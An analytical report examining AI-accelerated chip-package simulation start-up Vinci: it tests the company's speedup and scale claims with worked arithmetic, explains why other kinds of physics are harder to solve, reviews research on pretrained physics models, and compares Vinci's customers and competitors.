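Here f is the share of the original time that the step took, and s is how many times faster the step has become. If solving is 1,000 times faster and the whole job is 14 times faster, f is about 0.93. Solving would then have taken 13 of the original 14 days. It would now take 19 minutes, and other work would take the remaining day. If solving had taken only half of the original time, the whole job would be just under 2 times faster.

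Specialists' preparation, rework and queues probably account for most of the two weeks, so solving is unlikely to have taken 93% of the time. Suppose they took 12 days and solving took two. A solver 1,000 times faster would, by itself, shorten the wait only from 14 days to 12. To get it down to one day, Vinci would also have to cut about 11 days of the other work. Its automatic geometry and meshing might do that, especially if engineers no longer have to wait for a specialist.

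Once the automation is in place, the solver's speed hardly matters for a single design. A conventional GPU solver that is 10 times faster than the old one would need about five hours, so the engineer would have the result after 1.2 days. For this engineer, most of Vinci's value comes from the automation.

The same arithmetic applies to the figures from the Advantest podcast. If 100 simulations each need 30 hours on a conventional solver, the batch takes 3,000 hours. If 20 of them run 30 times faster, those take 20 hours in total. If the other 80 run 300 times faster, they add 8 hours, and the whole batch is 107 times faster. Even if those 80 took no time at all, the gain could not exceed 150. Kabaria was describing an early version, so the slow runs may be faster now, but an average of 1,000 would require nearly all of them to have become much faster.

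### The arithmetic of 15 billion unknowns

Vinci says in the October announcement, which Simplify reproduces, that it analyses designs with more than 15 billion degrees of freedom, or unknowns, "in minutes rather than hours or days". That is about 700 times as many as in the warpage model that Liu and colleagues solved on one GPU.

Fifteen billion is still too few for a uniform mesh of the objects Vinci describes. A 100 by 100 centimetre board needs 2.5 billion cells per layer at 20 microns, so 15 billion would cover six layers. A 100 by 100 millimetre package needs 10 billion cells per layer at 1 micron, so 15 billion would cover one and a half. A warpage calculation has three unknowns at each point, so it could cover a third as many layers.

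The mesh therefore has to be much coarser in most places. For a package with 26 layers, like the one Liu and colleagues modelled, a heat calculation has about 580 million cells per layer, with an average width of roughly 4 microns. If all of those cells were 1 micron wide, they would cover less than 6% of the layer. The 580 million cells may be enough if the finest wiring is confined to a few small areas, because large cells work well in solid copper or plain plastic. If fine wiring covers more of the package, the software has to average some of it.

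This fits with how Vinci's software derives averaged material properties from the real geometry. In the February release, "full-resolution" therefore probably means the software reads every feature in the layout, but doesn't necessarily give each one its own mesh cells. Semiconductor Engineering's summary of Vinci's white paper mentions package geometries with "hundreds of billions" of degrees of freedom, at least 13 times the October figure. The non-uniform mesh and the averaging may roughly account for the difference.

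Memory is the next obstacle. At 8 bytes per number, a list of 15 billion temperatures takes 120 gigabytes. AMD's MI300X, the GPU in the stacked-die study that Kabaria described to Chowdhry, has 192 gigabytes of memory, according to the conference slides *Enabling heterogenous integration through chiplet architectures* (2024). It could hold only one such list, and an iterative solver typically needs at least four, for the current answer, the residual and its working values.

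The table of coefficients is far larger. With 27 nonzero entries per row, 8 bytes for each value and 4 for its position, it takes

15 billion × 27 × 12 bytes ≈ 4.9 terabytes

That would fill 26 of these GPUs, and a server usually has eight. A warpage table with the same number of unknowns would be about three times larger, because each row has up to 81 entries. Vinci's software therefore probably doesn't store the table. A solver can instead use a well-known technique called a matrix-free method, which recomputes each coefficient from the cell's size and material whenever it is needed. This suits GPUs, which often calculate numbers faster than they can fetch them from memory. Vinci's "GPU-native physics kernels" may well work this way.

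The claim is plausible, although the announcement doesn't say how many minutes or GPUs the analysis took. Liu and colleagues needed about 62 seconds to solve for 21 million unknowns on one GPU. The time for a good multigrid solver grows roughly in proportion to the number of unknowns, so 15 billion would take about 12 hours on one GPU, or an hour and a half on eight that shared the work perfectly. Finishing in 30 minutes on eight GPUs would require a solver about three times faster than theirs, which would be a strong engineering result but far short of a 1,000-fold speedup.

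### The 30-minute warpage benchmark

The warpage benchmark in Vinci's February release took about 30 minutes from layout file to result, with no manual steps. This figure includes set-up, so it is more useful to an engineer than a solver time alone. But Vinci doesn't name the hardware or give the number of unknowns. The file size, about 1 gigabyte, is a poor substitute for that number. Layout formats can store a repeated shape once, with a list of its positions, so two files of the same size can describe very different amounts of geometry.

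According to the release, simulation at this scale is "not feasible with traditional simulation workflows". If so, there is no conventional run time to compare with, and the benchmark can't support the release's figure of 1,000. For a 30-minute run to be 1,000 times faster, the conventional job would have to take about three weeks. Even the two weeks that Albertson mentions, which include preparation and waiting, would give a factor of only 672.

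### What faster simulation changes

Kabaria told Nenni that evaluating many more designs matters much more than "raw simulation speed". The clearest example is a parameter sweep, in which an engineer simulates many versions of a design. Five bump spacings, four chip thicknesses, five lid materials and three cooling settings make 300 combinations.

Suppose it takes two days to write a script that sets up all 300 versions, and each one then takes five hours to solve. The sweep takes 64.5 days. A solver that is 1,000 times faster finishes all 300 runs in an hour and a half, so the total falls to just over two days, which is 31 times faster. If automation also cuts the set-up to one hour, the total is two and a half hours, which is 619 times faster. The overall speedup can come much closer to 1,000 for a sweep than for a single job because one set-up serves hundreds of runs. A very fast solver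 also helps a sweep far more than a moderately fast one does. With the one-hour set-up and a solver only 10 times faster than the old one, the sweep would still take more than six days.

Full packages take longer. At 30 minutes per version, 300 versions take 150 hours on one machine, or 15 hours on ten. If each version took 240 times as long, or five days, the sweep would take more than four years on one machine.

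Engineers who can't do 300 runs usually start from one design and change one thing at a time, which takes only 14 runs here. This can miss the best combination, because the best value for one part of the design may depend on the others. A thinner chip, for example, gives heat a shorter path up to the lid but less silicon in which to spread sideways, so the best thickness may depend on the lid and the cooling. Engineers can also use a conventional solver to test all the versions with a coarse, averaged model, then simulate only the best few in detail. This works well if the coarse model ranks the versions correctly.

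Running many versions also creates a source of error. An engineer who picks the coolest of 300 results tends to pick one whose temperature the software has underestimated. Suppose all 300 versions would really peak at 95°C, and the software's errors vary from version to version with a standard deviation of one degree. The coolest result would show a peak of about 92°C. The engineer should therefore run the best few versions through a trusted solver before choosing one.

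## From chip heat to other kinds of physics

Vinci sells simulations of heat conduction, thermo-mechanics (the stress and bending that heat causes) and convection. According to Dina, it now aims to simulate whole systems and intends to add vibration and electromagnetics later. The funding announcement, in Simplify's wording, lists vehicles, aircraft and satellites among the hardware Vinci wants to cover. *AI 助攻晶片設計邁向新界限 物理學 AI 加速模擬流程* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news summary, also lists fluid dynamics, presumably meaning flows more demanding than the convection Vinci already simulates.

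When Vinci covered only conduction and thermo-mechanics, its investor Eclipse wrote that the company would add "more than ten additional physics" over the coming quarters. Another version of the page omits the number. By October 2026, Vinci had announced one addition, convection.

The laws of physics lead to different kinds of equations, and a method that solves one kind quickly can fail on another. The usual argument for expecting success with chip heat to extend to other kinds of physics is that, as 葉 puts it, the laws stay the same and only the applications change. That is true of the laws, but it leaves out the differences between the equations. The equation for heat conduction in a solid is among the easiest to solve, and a chip package is hard because of its geometry.

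### Why heat conduction is easy to solve

After meshing, the steady heat equation becomes a linear system Ax = b, and its table of coefficients A is symmetric positive definite. "Symmetric" means that the coefficient linking point 1 to point 2 equals the one linking point 2 to point 1, because heat flows equally easily both ways. "Positive definite" means that the number xᵀAx is above zero for every x except a list of zeros. For the earlier example of three points in a row, with temperatures measured from that of the heat sink,

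xᵀAx = (x₁ − x₂)² + x₂²

which is a sum of squares and so can't be negative. Solving such a system is like finding the bottom of a bowl. There is exactly one lowest point, and a solver that keeps moving downhill will reach it.

The solutions are also smooth. If a chip's surface has hot and cold stripes that repeat every 10 microns, the pattern fades to 0.2% of its strength 10 microns down. A coarse grid can represent what remains, which is why multigrid methods work well here. Thermo-mechanical problems have the same favourable structure as long as the materials behave elastically.

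### Vibration

A structure that vibrates freely obeys

Kx = ω²Mx

K is the stiffness table from the warpage calculation, M holds the masses, x is the shape of the movement and ω is 2π times the frequency. This is an eigenvalue problem, so it has nonzero solutions only for certain values of ω. The solver has to find those values and the matching shapes, called modes. A simple example is two equal masses in a row between two walls, with three identical springs linking them to each other and to the walls. If each mass and each spring stiffness is 1, the solutions are ω² = 1, where the masses move together, and ω² = 3, where they move in opposite directions. Engineers need these frequencies because shaking a satellite at one of them during launch can break it.

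One way to find the lowest vibration mode is to guess its shape, treat that shape as a load, solve the ordinary stiffness problem, and repeat with the resulting shape. In the example with two masses, if the first guess moves only one of them, the ratio of their movements becomes 2:1, then 5:4, then 14:13, approaching the correct 1:1. Each round is a linear solve of the kind Vinci already does for warpage, so vibration is probably the most natural kind of physics for it to add.

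Two modes are harder to separate when their frequencies are close. Each round leaves a third of the unwanted mode in this example, but it would leave 98% if the two modes were at 100 and 101 hertz. More advanced solvers avoid this problem by computing many modes at once, but storing a hundred modes of a design with 15 billion unknowns would take 12 terabytes of memory at 8 bytes per number.

Vibration frequencies that are close together also cause trouble for a learned model. Suppose a device has two separate brackets that vibrate at 100 and 101 hertz. Making the first one 4% stiffer raises its frequency to 102 hertz, so the device's lowest mode is now a movement of the second bracket. This small design change completely changes the shape that the model should predict, which does not happen in steady heat conduction.

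### Electromagnetics

For steady currents, the voltage V obeys div(σ grad V) = 0, where σ is the electrical conductivity. This is the heat equation with different letters, and Vinci could probably offer voltage-drop calculations with little new mathematics. High-frequency signals are much harder because they travel as waves. For one component of the electric field, E, in a uniform material,

−div(grad E) − (2π ÷ wavelength)² E = source

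The subtraction can make the system indefinite, meaning that xᵀAx is positive for some x and negative for others. The bowl then becomes a saddle, which has no lowest point, so a solver can't reach the answer by moving downhill.

Two equations are enough to see the effect. Take a small heat-like system:

2x₁ − x₂ = b₁
−x₁ + 2x₂ = b₂

The simple iterative solver from the three-point example reduces the error to a quarter in every round. Now imitate the wave term by subtracting 1.5 from each 2:

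0.5x₁ − x₂ = b₁
−x₁ + 0.5x₂ = b₂

The same solver now multiplies the error by four in every round, so the error grows about a millionfold in ten rounds. GMRES, the iterative method that DeepOHeat-v1 uses, avoids this growth but may need a very large number of rounds.

Multigrid also loses much of its advantage, because the coarse grids that help so much with heat are of little use for waves. A mesh needs roughly ten points per wavelength to represent a wave reasonably well, and a grid with one point per wavelength cannot represent it at all. Even ten points are too few over long distances. With that spacing, the simplest scheme gets the wavelength wrong by about 1.7%, and the error accumulates until, after 30 wavelengths, the computed wave has peaks where the real one has troughs.

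A small residual is weaker evidence of accuracy here, too. Subtracting 1.01 instead of 1.5 puts the system close to a resonance. An imbalance of 0.01 in both equations then means x₁ and x₂ are each off by 1, whereas the same imbalance in the heat-like system would put them off by 0.01. Vinci seems to rely on a residual check for its "guaranteed accuracy", so it would need a much stricter tolerance to promise the same for antennas or fast signal lines.

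### Moving air and coupled systems

In a fluid that moves with velocity u, the steady heat equation gains a term for the heat that the fluid carries along:

density × heat capacity × (u · grad T) = div(k grad T) + q

The system is no longer symmetric, because air warms what is downstream of it far more than what is upstream. A simple scheme can then compute false hot and cold ripples unless the cells are smaller than a limit, which is about 44 microns for air at 1 metre per second. Engineers can use larger cells if the scheme takes its temperatures from the upstream side, but this blurs the result.

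The velocity itself comes from the Navier–Stokes equations. For air at ordinary speeds they are

density × (∂u/∂t + u · grad u) = −grad p + viscosity × div(grad u)

together with div u = 0, where p is the pressure. The term u · grad u multiplies the velocity by its own gradient, so the equations are nonlinear, and doubling the speed quadruples this term. One can't scale or add solutions as one can with heat. At high speed the flow becomes turbulent and breaks into eddies of many sizes.

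The number of cells needed to resolve every eddy grows roughly as the Reynolds number (speed × size ÷ kinematic viscosity) to the power 9/4. For air moving at 3 metres per second through a two-centimetre gap in an electronics enclosure, the Reynolds number is about 4,000, so resolving every eddy takes about 130 million cells. Vinci already reports designs with 15 billion unknowns, about a hundred times that number. For a car four metres long moving at 30 metres per second, the Reynolds number is about 8 million and the estimate rises to 3.4 million billion cells, more than 200,000 times Vinci's figure. Simulating airflow in an electronics enclosure is therefore a poor test of whether the software could handle a car or an aircraft.

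Engineers usually average out the eddies and estimate their effect with a turbulence model. In *When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models*, Farazpay and Bora (2026) trained small networks on one-dimensional equations and penalised violations of the governing equation. The penalty reduced the error on a fine grid. On the coarsest grids, it made the error for two nonlinear equations five to six times larger than with ordinary training, because an averaged flow doesn't satisfy the equation for the full flow. This didn't happen with their heat equation, which had uniform conductivity. A check against the equations can therefore make a correct flow prediction less accurate if the mesh is too coarse and the turbulence model is poor.

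Simulating a whole system requires modelling how different kinds of physics interact. AMD's Brian Amick said in the announcement, which Simplify reproduces, that engineers have to understand how electrical, thermal and physical behaviour interact across chip, package and board. Suppose a chip produces 100 watts plus another half a watt of leakage for each degree it warms, and its cooling lets it warm by half a degree per watt. A heat simulation that ignores the leakage gives a rise of 50 degrees, but the real rise is 66.7. Software that alternates between calculating the power and the temperature reaches the correct figure in a few rounds. If the cooling were four times worse, each degree of warming would cause another full degree, and the calculation would never converge, however accurate the two separate solvers were.

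### What could carry over

Vinci's geometry software is the part most likely to carry over to other kinds of physics. They all need a mesh, and Kabaria's doctoral work on meshing should help with brackets and engine parts. But a chip layout consists of flat layers, while an aircraft is an assembly of curved parts from many suppliers, with bolts, seals and gaps. Heat conduction needs a mesh of only the solid parts, whereas airflow needs a mesh of the air around them, with very thin cells against the surface. Averaging also has to be redone for each kind of physics, because the thermal conductivity of a layer of solder bumps gives no information about its stiffness or its effect on a signal.

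Vinci can also reuse part of its GPU code. Routines that split a mesh across several processors, or compute coefficients without storing them, would work for many equations with modest changes. The solver built on them is harder to reuse, as the two small systems above show. Vinci could probably adapt its warpage solver for vibration, but it would need substantially new numerical methods for high-frequency electromagnetics and turbulent flow.

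The most ambitious argument is that a learned model can apply what it learns from one set of phenomena to others. *Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations* (2026) makes this argument by describing diffusion and advection (transport by a moving fluid) as structures that many equations share. A network that has learned how heat spreads would then need fewer examples to learn how a chemical spreads.

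*Eradicating Negative Transfer in Multi-Physics Foundation Models via Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) argues the opposite. When equations differ sharply, training one set of weights on all of them can make what the model learns about one physical mechanism overwrite what it learned about another. For example, heat flow erases fine detail, while a wave can carry it a long way, so the same weights would have to model opposite behaviours.

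Kabaria once described a separate model for each phenomenon, so it isn't clear whether Vinci depends on shared learning. When Vinci advertised a "single, pre-trained" model in February, it may have meant only that every customer gets the same weights for warpage.

### Does training on several kinds of physics help?

The cleanest experiment would be to train the same network on several kinds of physics and on each kind alone, then compare the results. Anima Anandkumar and Benedikt Jenik founded the start-up Accelerated Understanding to build one model for the physical world. In an interview summarized in Summify's *Faster Chips Designs That Don't Melt*, they described a similar comparison, saying that one large model trained on several areas performed better than equally large models trained on one area each. The summary has no error figures. According to a news report carried by Euronext,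 the company has trained models with up to a trillion weights and says that one handled 5 trillion pieces of data in a single prompt. That is over 300 times Vinci's 15 billion unknowns, but it measures capacity, not accuracy.

Polymathic AI's Walrus is the best-known research model of this kind. Its developers trained it on 15 terabytes of simulations covering 19 scenarios, from merging neutron stars to sound waves. Lead developer Michael McCabe told the Simons Foundation that he hopes this broad training will help the model generalise to physics that is new to a user's field. The foundation's article doesn't compare Walrus with the same network trained on one scenario. All 19 scenarios involve fluids or fluid-like systems, so even a very good result would be weak evidence about a model for solid chip packages.

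de Carvalho and Malossi (2025), in *Towards a Foundation Model for Partial Differential Equations Across Physics Domains*, do give numbers. Their pretrained model, PDE-FM, was the most accurate on six of twelve datasets and had a 46% lower average error than earlier neural operators. But PDE-FM also has a new architecture, which could account for much of the gain.

*Geometry Meets Physics* (2026) isolates the effect better because it compares the same network with and without pretraining on simple equations. Pretraining reduced the error by 10 to 25% on harder problems that change over time, including a car-crash dataset. With only 16, 32 or 64 training examples, it reduced the squared error for a single step by about 30%, which is a reduction of about 16% in the error itself. These gains are useful but far too small to turn an unreliable model into one that engineers can trust at sign-off.

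In other experiments, pretraining did harm. Farazpay and Bora pretrained a network on several other equations, then gave it 16 examples of Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow. Its error was 0.186, compared with 0.094 for a network trained only on those 16 examples. Pretraining on a meaningless but smooth random rule had little effect either way. Farazpay and Bora had only four families of equations to train on, all in one dimension, and they caution that larger and more varied training could give a different result.

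In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test. They measured the errors of five architectures, including the General Physics Transformer, on eight kinds of physics. Pretraining made the results worse in 15 of the 40 combinations (37.5%). Larger pretrained models did worse than small ones in a quarter of the cases.

Their results also depend heavily on the kind of physics. Fisher–KPP, an equation for something that diffuses and grows, was the easiest for most models, with a typical error of about 1%. Kolmogorov flow, a swirling flow that can become turbulent, was harder than average for all 20 versions of the models. Waves were easier than average for two of the architectures, but one version of a third architecture had an error of 133%, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere. A model that does well on a diffusion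 problem such as heat may still do poorly on flow or waves.

Solid mechanics raises a further doubt. *Out-of-distribution transfer of PDE foundation models to material dynamics under extreme loading* (2026) tested two pretrained models on shock waves and fracture. Pretraining could help when there were few examples of the new problem, but it helped less as examples were added. The paper concludes that training mainly on fluids may not be enough for such problems. Vinci generates its own training simulations and can produce more if it pays for the computing, so pretraining may help it less.

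Some developers don't share one entire model across all kinds of physics. *HotPOT* (2026) uses one network to process the recent history of any system, but a separate predictor and numerical update for each family of equations. NVIDIA's Apollo, according to Costa in *One Giant Leap for AI Physics*, is a family of models optimised for different kinds of physics. Vinci could sensibly use specialised components or models too.

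So far, the published gains from other kinds of physics are moderate and unreliable, and most come from models that developers fine-tuned on the new problem. Vinci ships its model without fine-tuning it for customers, so it would have to do all that training in advance. It should expect to need new training data, a new solver and new accuracy tests for most of the physics on its list. Its work on heat will save some of that effort, but probably not most of it.

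### From predicting a design to proposing one

Vinci also wants its software to suggest design changes. An optimiser is a program that varies a design's parameters to improve a score, such as the peak temperature. With 1,000 parameters, changing them one at a time to see how each affects the score would take 1,001 simulations. The adjoint method instead solves two systems, the original and a related one whose solution gives the effect of every parameter at once. For heat conduction, the related system has the same table A, so Vinci could use its existing solver.

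The harder problem is that an optimiser tends to find a learned model's errors. Suppose the true peak temperature of a chip is

80 + 2t + 8 ÷ t degrees

where t is the thickness of the silicon in hundreds of microns. Thinner silicon gives heat a shorter way out, but below a certain point heat can no longer spread sideways well enough. The best thickness is 200 microns, at 88°C. Now suppose that a model has learned only from chips between 300 and 600 microns thick and has fitted a straight line. It is right to within a quarter of a degree over that whole range, so it would pass any test on similar designs.

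An optimiser that can choose any thickness between 50 and 600 microns will choose 50, where the model predicts the lowest temperature, 84.8°C. But the real chip would reach 97°C, the worst result in the range. The optimiser chooses that design only because of the model's error. An engineer who picks from a fixed list of 300 designs faces less of this risk, because the list wasn't made by searching for low predictions.

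More parameters make such gaps harder to avoid. If the training examples cover 90% of the range of each of 50 independent parameters, they cover only 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent, of the possible combinations, and an optimiser can search the rest.

The standard remedy is to limit each step to designs close to ones that a trusted solver has already checked. In the example, a limit of 100 microns would take the optimiser from 300 to 200, where the model predicts 87.1°C and the solver returns 88°C. The model predicts a lower temperature for the next step, to 100 microns, but the solver returns 90°C, so the search goes back to 200. This method finds the best design but requires a solver run at every step. If Vinci's software corrects every prediction with a solver anyway, it already does these runs.

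There is little public evidence on how well learned models perform in such a loop. *PhysicsBench* (2026) notes that researchers usually test models that generate designs separately from models that predict behaviour, although engineers need both for the same job.

Even with a perfect heat solver, the optimiser could produce designs that fail for reasons the simulation leaves out. If its only goal is to keep a satellite's electronics cool, it might put a heavy block of copper on thin supports, because thick ones would let in heat from a warmer part of the frame. The simulated temperatures would be correct, but the supports could snap during launch. Vinci will therefore need to simulate vibration and limit weight before its software can safely propose that kind of design.

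## Customers and competitors

### Benchmarks, pilots and production use

A chip company usually adopts new simulation software in stages. It starts with a benchmark, in which engineers run the software on designs for which they already have trusted results and compare the two. The company can stop there without buying anything. In a pilot, one team tries the software on current work for a limited time, often alongside the old tool. In a production deployment, engineers use the results to make decisions about real products, normally under a regular contract.

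Public statements about Vinci's customers mix these stages:

| Date | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Three semiconductor manufacturers have deployed the software, and more than ten companies have benchmarked it | Vinci |
| February 2026 | "Production use at leading hardware companies", and more than ten benchmarks | Vinci |
| April 2026 | "Deployed at more than a dozen" semiconductor and electronics organisations | Kabaria, to Nenni |
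| June 2026 | "In production with paying customers" | Kabaria, to Chowdhry |
| 2026, month unknown | About 14 semiconductor companies reportedly use it for stress analysis | Electronics For You |
| October 2026 | Runs on "production engineering programmes" | Vinci's announcement, in Simplify |
| October 2026 | Two pilot deployments, to become 20 | Kabaria, to Reuters, in Dina |

The benchmark figure is the only one that appears twice in the same terms, and it was "more than ten" both times. The only clear count of production deployments is the three manufacturers in December 2025, so there is no later count to compare it with.

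The increase from three deployments to more than twelve in the four months to April seems more likely to reflect a broader count than rapid growth. SiliconANGLE's *Vinci nabs $46M to speed up chip simulations with AI* (2025) treats the companies that ran benchmarks as separate from the three that had deployed the software. Adding the three to the "more than ten" that ran benchmarks gives at least 14, which fits both Kabaria's "more than a dozen" and the later figure of about 14. A company that benchmarks secret designs will normally install the software on its own machines, so Vinci could truthfully call all of these "deployed", though many of the companies may only have tested it.

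The figure of two pilots is harder to explain. Three manufacturers had deployed the software ten months earlier, so Kabaria can hardly have meant that only two companies were using it. He probably meant trials then under way with companies that were not yet production customers. But he may have meant much larger roll-outs, or a reporter may have chosen the word "pilot". In any case, the figure doesn't show that Vinci has lost customers, and the target of 20 is comparable only with a future count of pilots.

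Vinci also said in December that "over half of the world's top 20 semiconductor companies" had validated its software. If these are the companies that ran the benchmarks, Vinci has already shown its product to most of its biggest prospects. Even if 11 of them started pilots, Vinci would need nine more from smaller chip companies or other industries to reach 20 pilots.

Some evidence of heavy use comes from Eclipse, an investor in Vinci. It reported that one engineer ran more than 20,000 simulations in 24 hours, or one every 4.3 seconds, but it didn't name the engineer's employer. These jobs must have been much smaller than the full packages that take 30 minutes each, unless many machines shared the work. A benchmark needs only tens of runs, so this looks more like real design exploration.

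### How a test becomes a contract

Kabaria watches for what he calls the "moment of authority", when engineers stop comparing every result with their old tool and start putting Vinci's temperature maps into presentations for colleagues and suppliers, under their own names. He says in *The Physics Problem Nobody Solved for 60 Years* that Vinci waits until then to start a larger discussion with procurement staff or the head of hardware engineering. Outsiders can't observe this signal, but it is a sensible one because an engineer who presents a wrong temperature will have to answer for it.

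Vinci charges by usage, whereas much engineering software is priced per user or licence. Kabaria admits that this lengthens negotiations with large companies. It also makes the number of customers a poor guide to the size of the business, because a company that runs thousands of simulations a day and one that runs ten a month would both count as production customers.

In February, Vinci promised that customers would need no "forward-deployed engineering", meaning no Vinci engineers stationed with them. That may be true of installation, but selling the product takes a lot of skilled work. Kabaria told Chowdhry that his staff work with customers to map their existing workflows and show them Vinci's results beside those of the tools they trust. Twenty such pilots would be a heavy load for a company of about 70 people, which is presumably one reason it is hiring.

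Existing customers may help with this. According to the podcast write-up, chip companies are already introducing Vinci to the teams that design the circuit boards their chips go on. Those teams face similar heat and warpage problems and have reason to want results that match their chip supplier's.

### AMD as investor, supporter and partner

AMD is the only chip company named in Vinci's funding announcement, and it has more than one role. Sagi Paz, the head of AMD Ventures, said in SiliconANGLE's *physical AI investments power AMD ecosystem growth* (2026) that AMD Ventures invests between $1 million and tens of millions of dollars in a company. Its share of the $250 million is therefore probably modest. Paz said AMD gets most excited about companies it can help in ways other investors can't.

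AMD says it offers start-ups in its portfolio access to its GPUs, help from its engineers with tuning software, introductions to customers, joint selling and publicity for benchmark results. These start-ups can expect AMD's public support whether or not its own designers use their products, so the supportive statement from AMD's Brian Amick is weaker evidence than one from an unconnected chip company would be.

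Kabaria's description of Vinci's relationship with AMD leaves open whether AMD is a customer. Albertson presents "Vinci's work with" AMD as an example of how chipmakers are seeking outside engineering expertise. But in the trade-show interview that the article reports, Kabaria said that AMD designs some of the best AI hardware and that Vinci's software "also works on" it, which describes a technical partnership.

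The stacked-die study that Kabaria described to Chowdhry gives a stronger hint. Vinci ran it for "one of the largest semiconductor companies", which Kabaria did not name. The study ran on AMD's MI300X, a GPU that contains dies stacked with hybrid bonding. The package being studied used SoIC, a stacking technology from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC that AMD also uses. AMD is an obvious candidate, but other TSMC customers can buy SoIC too, and Vinci could have used AMD's GPUs for any of them.

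AMD also promotes Ansys Discovery, a design-stage simulation program, on its workstation processors, and gives an example in which runs take 10 to 15 minutes instead of hours. It therefore doesn't depend on Vinci for fast simulation. AMD wants simulation software from any developer to run well on its hardware.

AMD's investment may reduce Vinci's sales to Nvidia and Intel, which compete with AMD and might hesitate to trust a company it partly owns with their unreleased designs. Vinci's best answer to that concern is that it never receives the designs.

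### Why the firewall matters

Besides a layout, engineers have to give Vinci's software the number of layers, the thickness and material of each, and whether heat moves through them faster in some directions than in others, according to SiliconANGLE's 2025 article. Much of this information describes the manufacturing process, and chip designers typically get it under a confidentiality agreement from the foundry, the company that makes their chips. They may therefore not have the right to upload it to a start-up's cloud.

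Vinci ships the same model to companies that compete with each other, so if it trained the model on customers' designs, each of those customers would be improving its rivals' tool. The weights could also retain traces of the designs. Researchers have recovered passages of training text from language models, and chip companies would not want to risk the same happening with their layouts. Hof mentions the reduced exposure of customers' designs as a benefit of training on physics equations.

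Neither feature is unique to Vinci. Established simulation programs have run on customers' machines for decades, and they don't learn from customers' designs unless asked to. A company can also train a surrogate model on its own past simulations without sending any data outside. Vinci's advantage over surrogates is therefore mostly convenience. A customer can try the software on a new chip without first assembling a training set.

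Secrecy also makes it harder for Vinci to fix its model's errors. If the model does badly on an unusual package, its developers can't look at the design to see why. They have to reproduce the problem with an artificial design, which could be slow.

### Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens

Kabaria told Chowdhry that most of Vinci's competition is "decades of muscle memory" about how simulation works. Much of that habit involves products from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. Synopsys and Cadence are the biggest suppliers of electronic design automation (EDA), the software engineers use to design chips, and Siemens also has a large EDA business. All three have moved further into physics simulation. Siemens bought Altair for about $10 billion in March 2025, and Synopsys completed its purchase of Ansys, a leading simulation company, for about $35 billion that July. In September, Cadence agreed to buy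 the engineering-simulation business of the Swedish company Hexagon.

Their main products for heat and stress in electronics use conventional solvers, and the AI features come on top:

| Company | Products | How they calculate | AI feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synopsys, with Ansys | RedHawk-SC Electrothermal, Icepak | Solver | SimAI, a surrogate that a customer trains on past simulations |
| Cadence | Celsius Studio | Solver | Optimality, which chooses the next designs to simulate |
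| Siemens, with Altair | Calibre 3DThermal, Calibre 3DStress, Flotherm | Solver | PhysicsAI, a surrogate that a customer trains on past simulations |

RedHawk-SC Electrothermal computes temperatures and mechanical stress in packages with several dies, and Icepak simulates the air or liquid that cools electronics. Celsius Studio combines finite elements for solid parts with a fluid solver for the air around them. Calibre 3DThermal takes the solver from Flotherm, an older program for electronics cooling, and connects it to Calibre, which chip designers use to check layouts before manufacture. Calibre 3DStress computes stress and warpage instead of temperature.

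SimAI and PhysicsAI are the most direct alternatives to Vinci's learned model because they also predict whole fields, but they need training for each kind of design. Cadence's Optimality saves time by reducing the number of designs an engineer has to simulate. If it finds a package in 30 simulations that is as good as one the engineer would have found in 300, the search takes a tenth of the computing time. A solver still calculates every temperature the engineer sees. None of the three is a pretrained model meant for any new chip package, which is what Vinci says it has.

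The three companies' biggest advantage is that their simulation tools connect to the rest of the design process. For example, if a company sells both a power-analysis program and a heat solver, the two can exchange results automatically until power, leakage and temperature agree. SiliconANGLE reported at launch that Vinci's software returned its results as a spreadsheet file with optional graphs. An engineer can build a link from the file to a power-analysis program, but has to maintain it.

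Established vendors also have an advantage at sign-off. Foundries such as TSMC test and certify tools for particular manufacturing processes. A design team that uses a certified tool can rely on the foundry's checks as well as its own, and often has years of measurements from earlier chips to compare with the tool's predictions. In its February release, Vinci called its results suitable for sign-off but mentioned no foundry certification. A newcomer can earn certification, but it takes time and the foundry's cooperation.

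Vinci has not settled on how directly to compete with these products. Hof describes Vinci's software as an alternative to finite element analysis. Electronics For You says that Vinci intends to add a layer to existing EDA tools without replacing them, and Vinci made a similar point in February. An added layer is easier to sell because customers can keep the tools they trust, but they then pay for both.

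### Nvidia's two roles

Nvidia, AMD's main competitor in AI chips, supplies tools to the whole field. Its PhysicsNeMo is an open-source toolkit for building and training physics models, so start-ups and engineering companies don't have to write that software from scratch. Its Apollo models give developers a starting point. Nvidia also supplies the software behind COMSOL's faster direct solver, which uses no learned model.

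Nvidia also invests in the field. It bought $2 billion of Synopsys shares in December 2025 and joined PhysicsX's funding round in June 2026. These investments make commercial sense whichever method wins, because learned models and GPU solvers both need GPUs. Nvidia's tools also make it cheaper for other companies to start competing with Vinci. But the tools don't provide the automatic treatment of chip layouts that Vinci has built, so a competitor would still have a lot of work to do.

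### PhysicsX and other start-ups

PhysicsX, the London company that Temasek also backs, has taken almost the opposite approach to Vinci's. Vinci started with one industry and two kinds of physics, and gives everyone the same model. PhysicsX serves more than half a dozen industries, including semiconductors, industrial machinery and cars, and provides dozens of templates that customers can use to adapt its platform to their projects, according to *PhysicsX reels in $300M to speed up hardware design with AI* (Deutscher, 2026).

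PhysicsX's models are neural operators, and the company produces some of the training examples itself. For cars, its staff chose 260 baseline designs, and a program called the Data Factory creates variations of them. Like Vinci, PhysicsX can therefore train without customers' designs, though a car unlike any of the 260 would be a harder test for the model. Other PhysicsX models cover several interacting phenomena, such as the current in a chip and the heat it generates, which brings the company close to Vinci's market.

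PhysicsX is also larger, with 300 employees, twice as many as a year earlier. It says its booked revenue tripled over the same period. Deutscher reports that Siemens and Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, invested in PhysicsX alongside Nvidia. Siemens can therefore benefit from this kind of AI through its own PhysicsAI, its collaboration with PhysicsX, and its stake in the company.

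Mistral, a French company best known for language models, entered AI physics simulation in May 2026, when the start-up Emmi AI joined it. Mistral (2026) describes models that learn from solver outputs and predict whole physical fields in seconds on one GPU. Each model covers a family of designs, and Mistral expects to retrain or fine-tune for other kinds of physics. It keeps conventional solvers for verification and unusual cases, a more cautious promise than Vinci's. Mistral lists heat in chips and packages among the uses and names ASML, Airbus, Safran and Siemens Energy as partners, but does not say which of them use the physics models.

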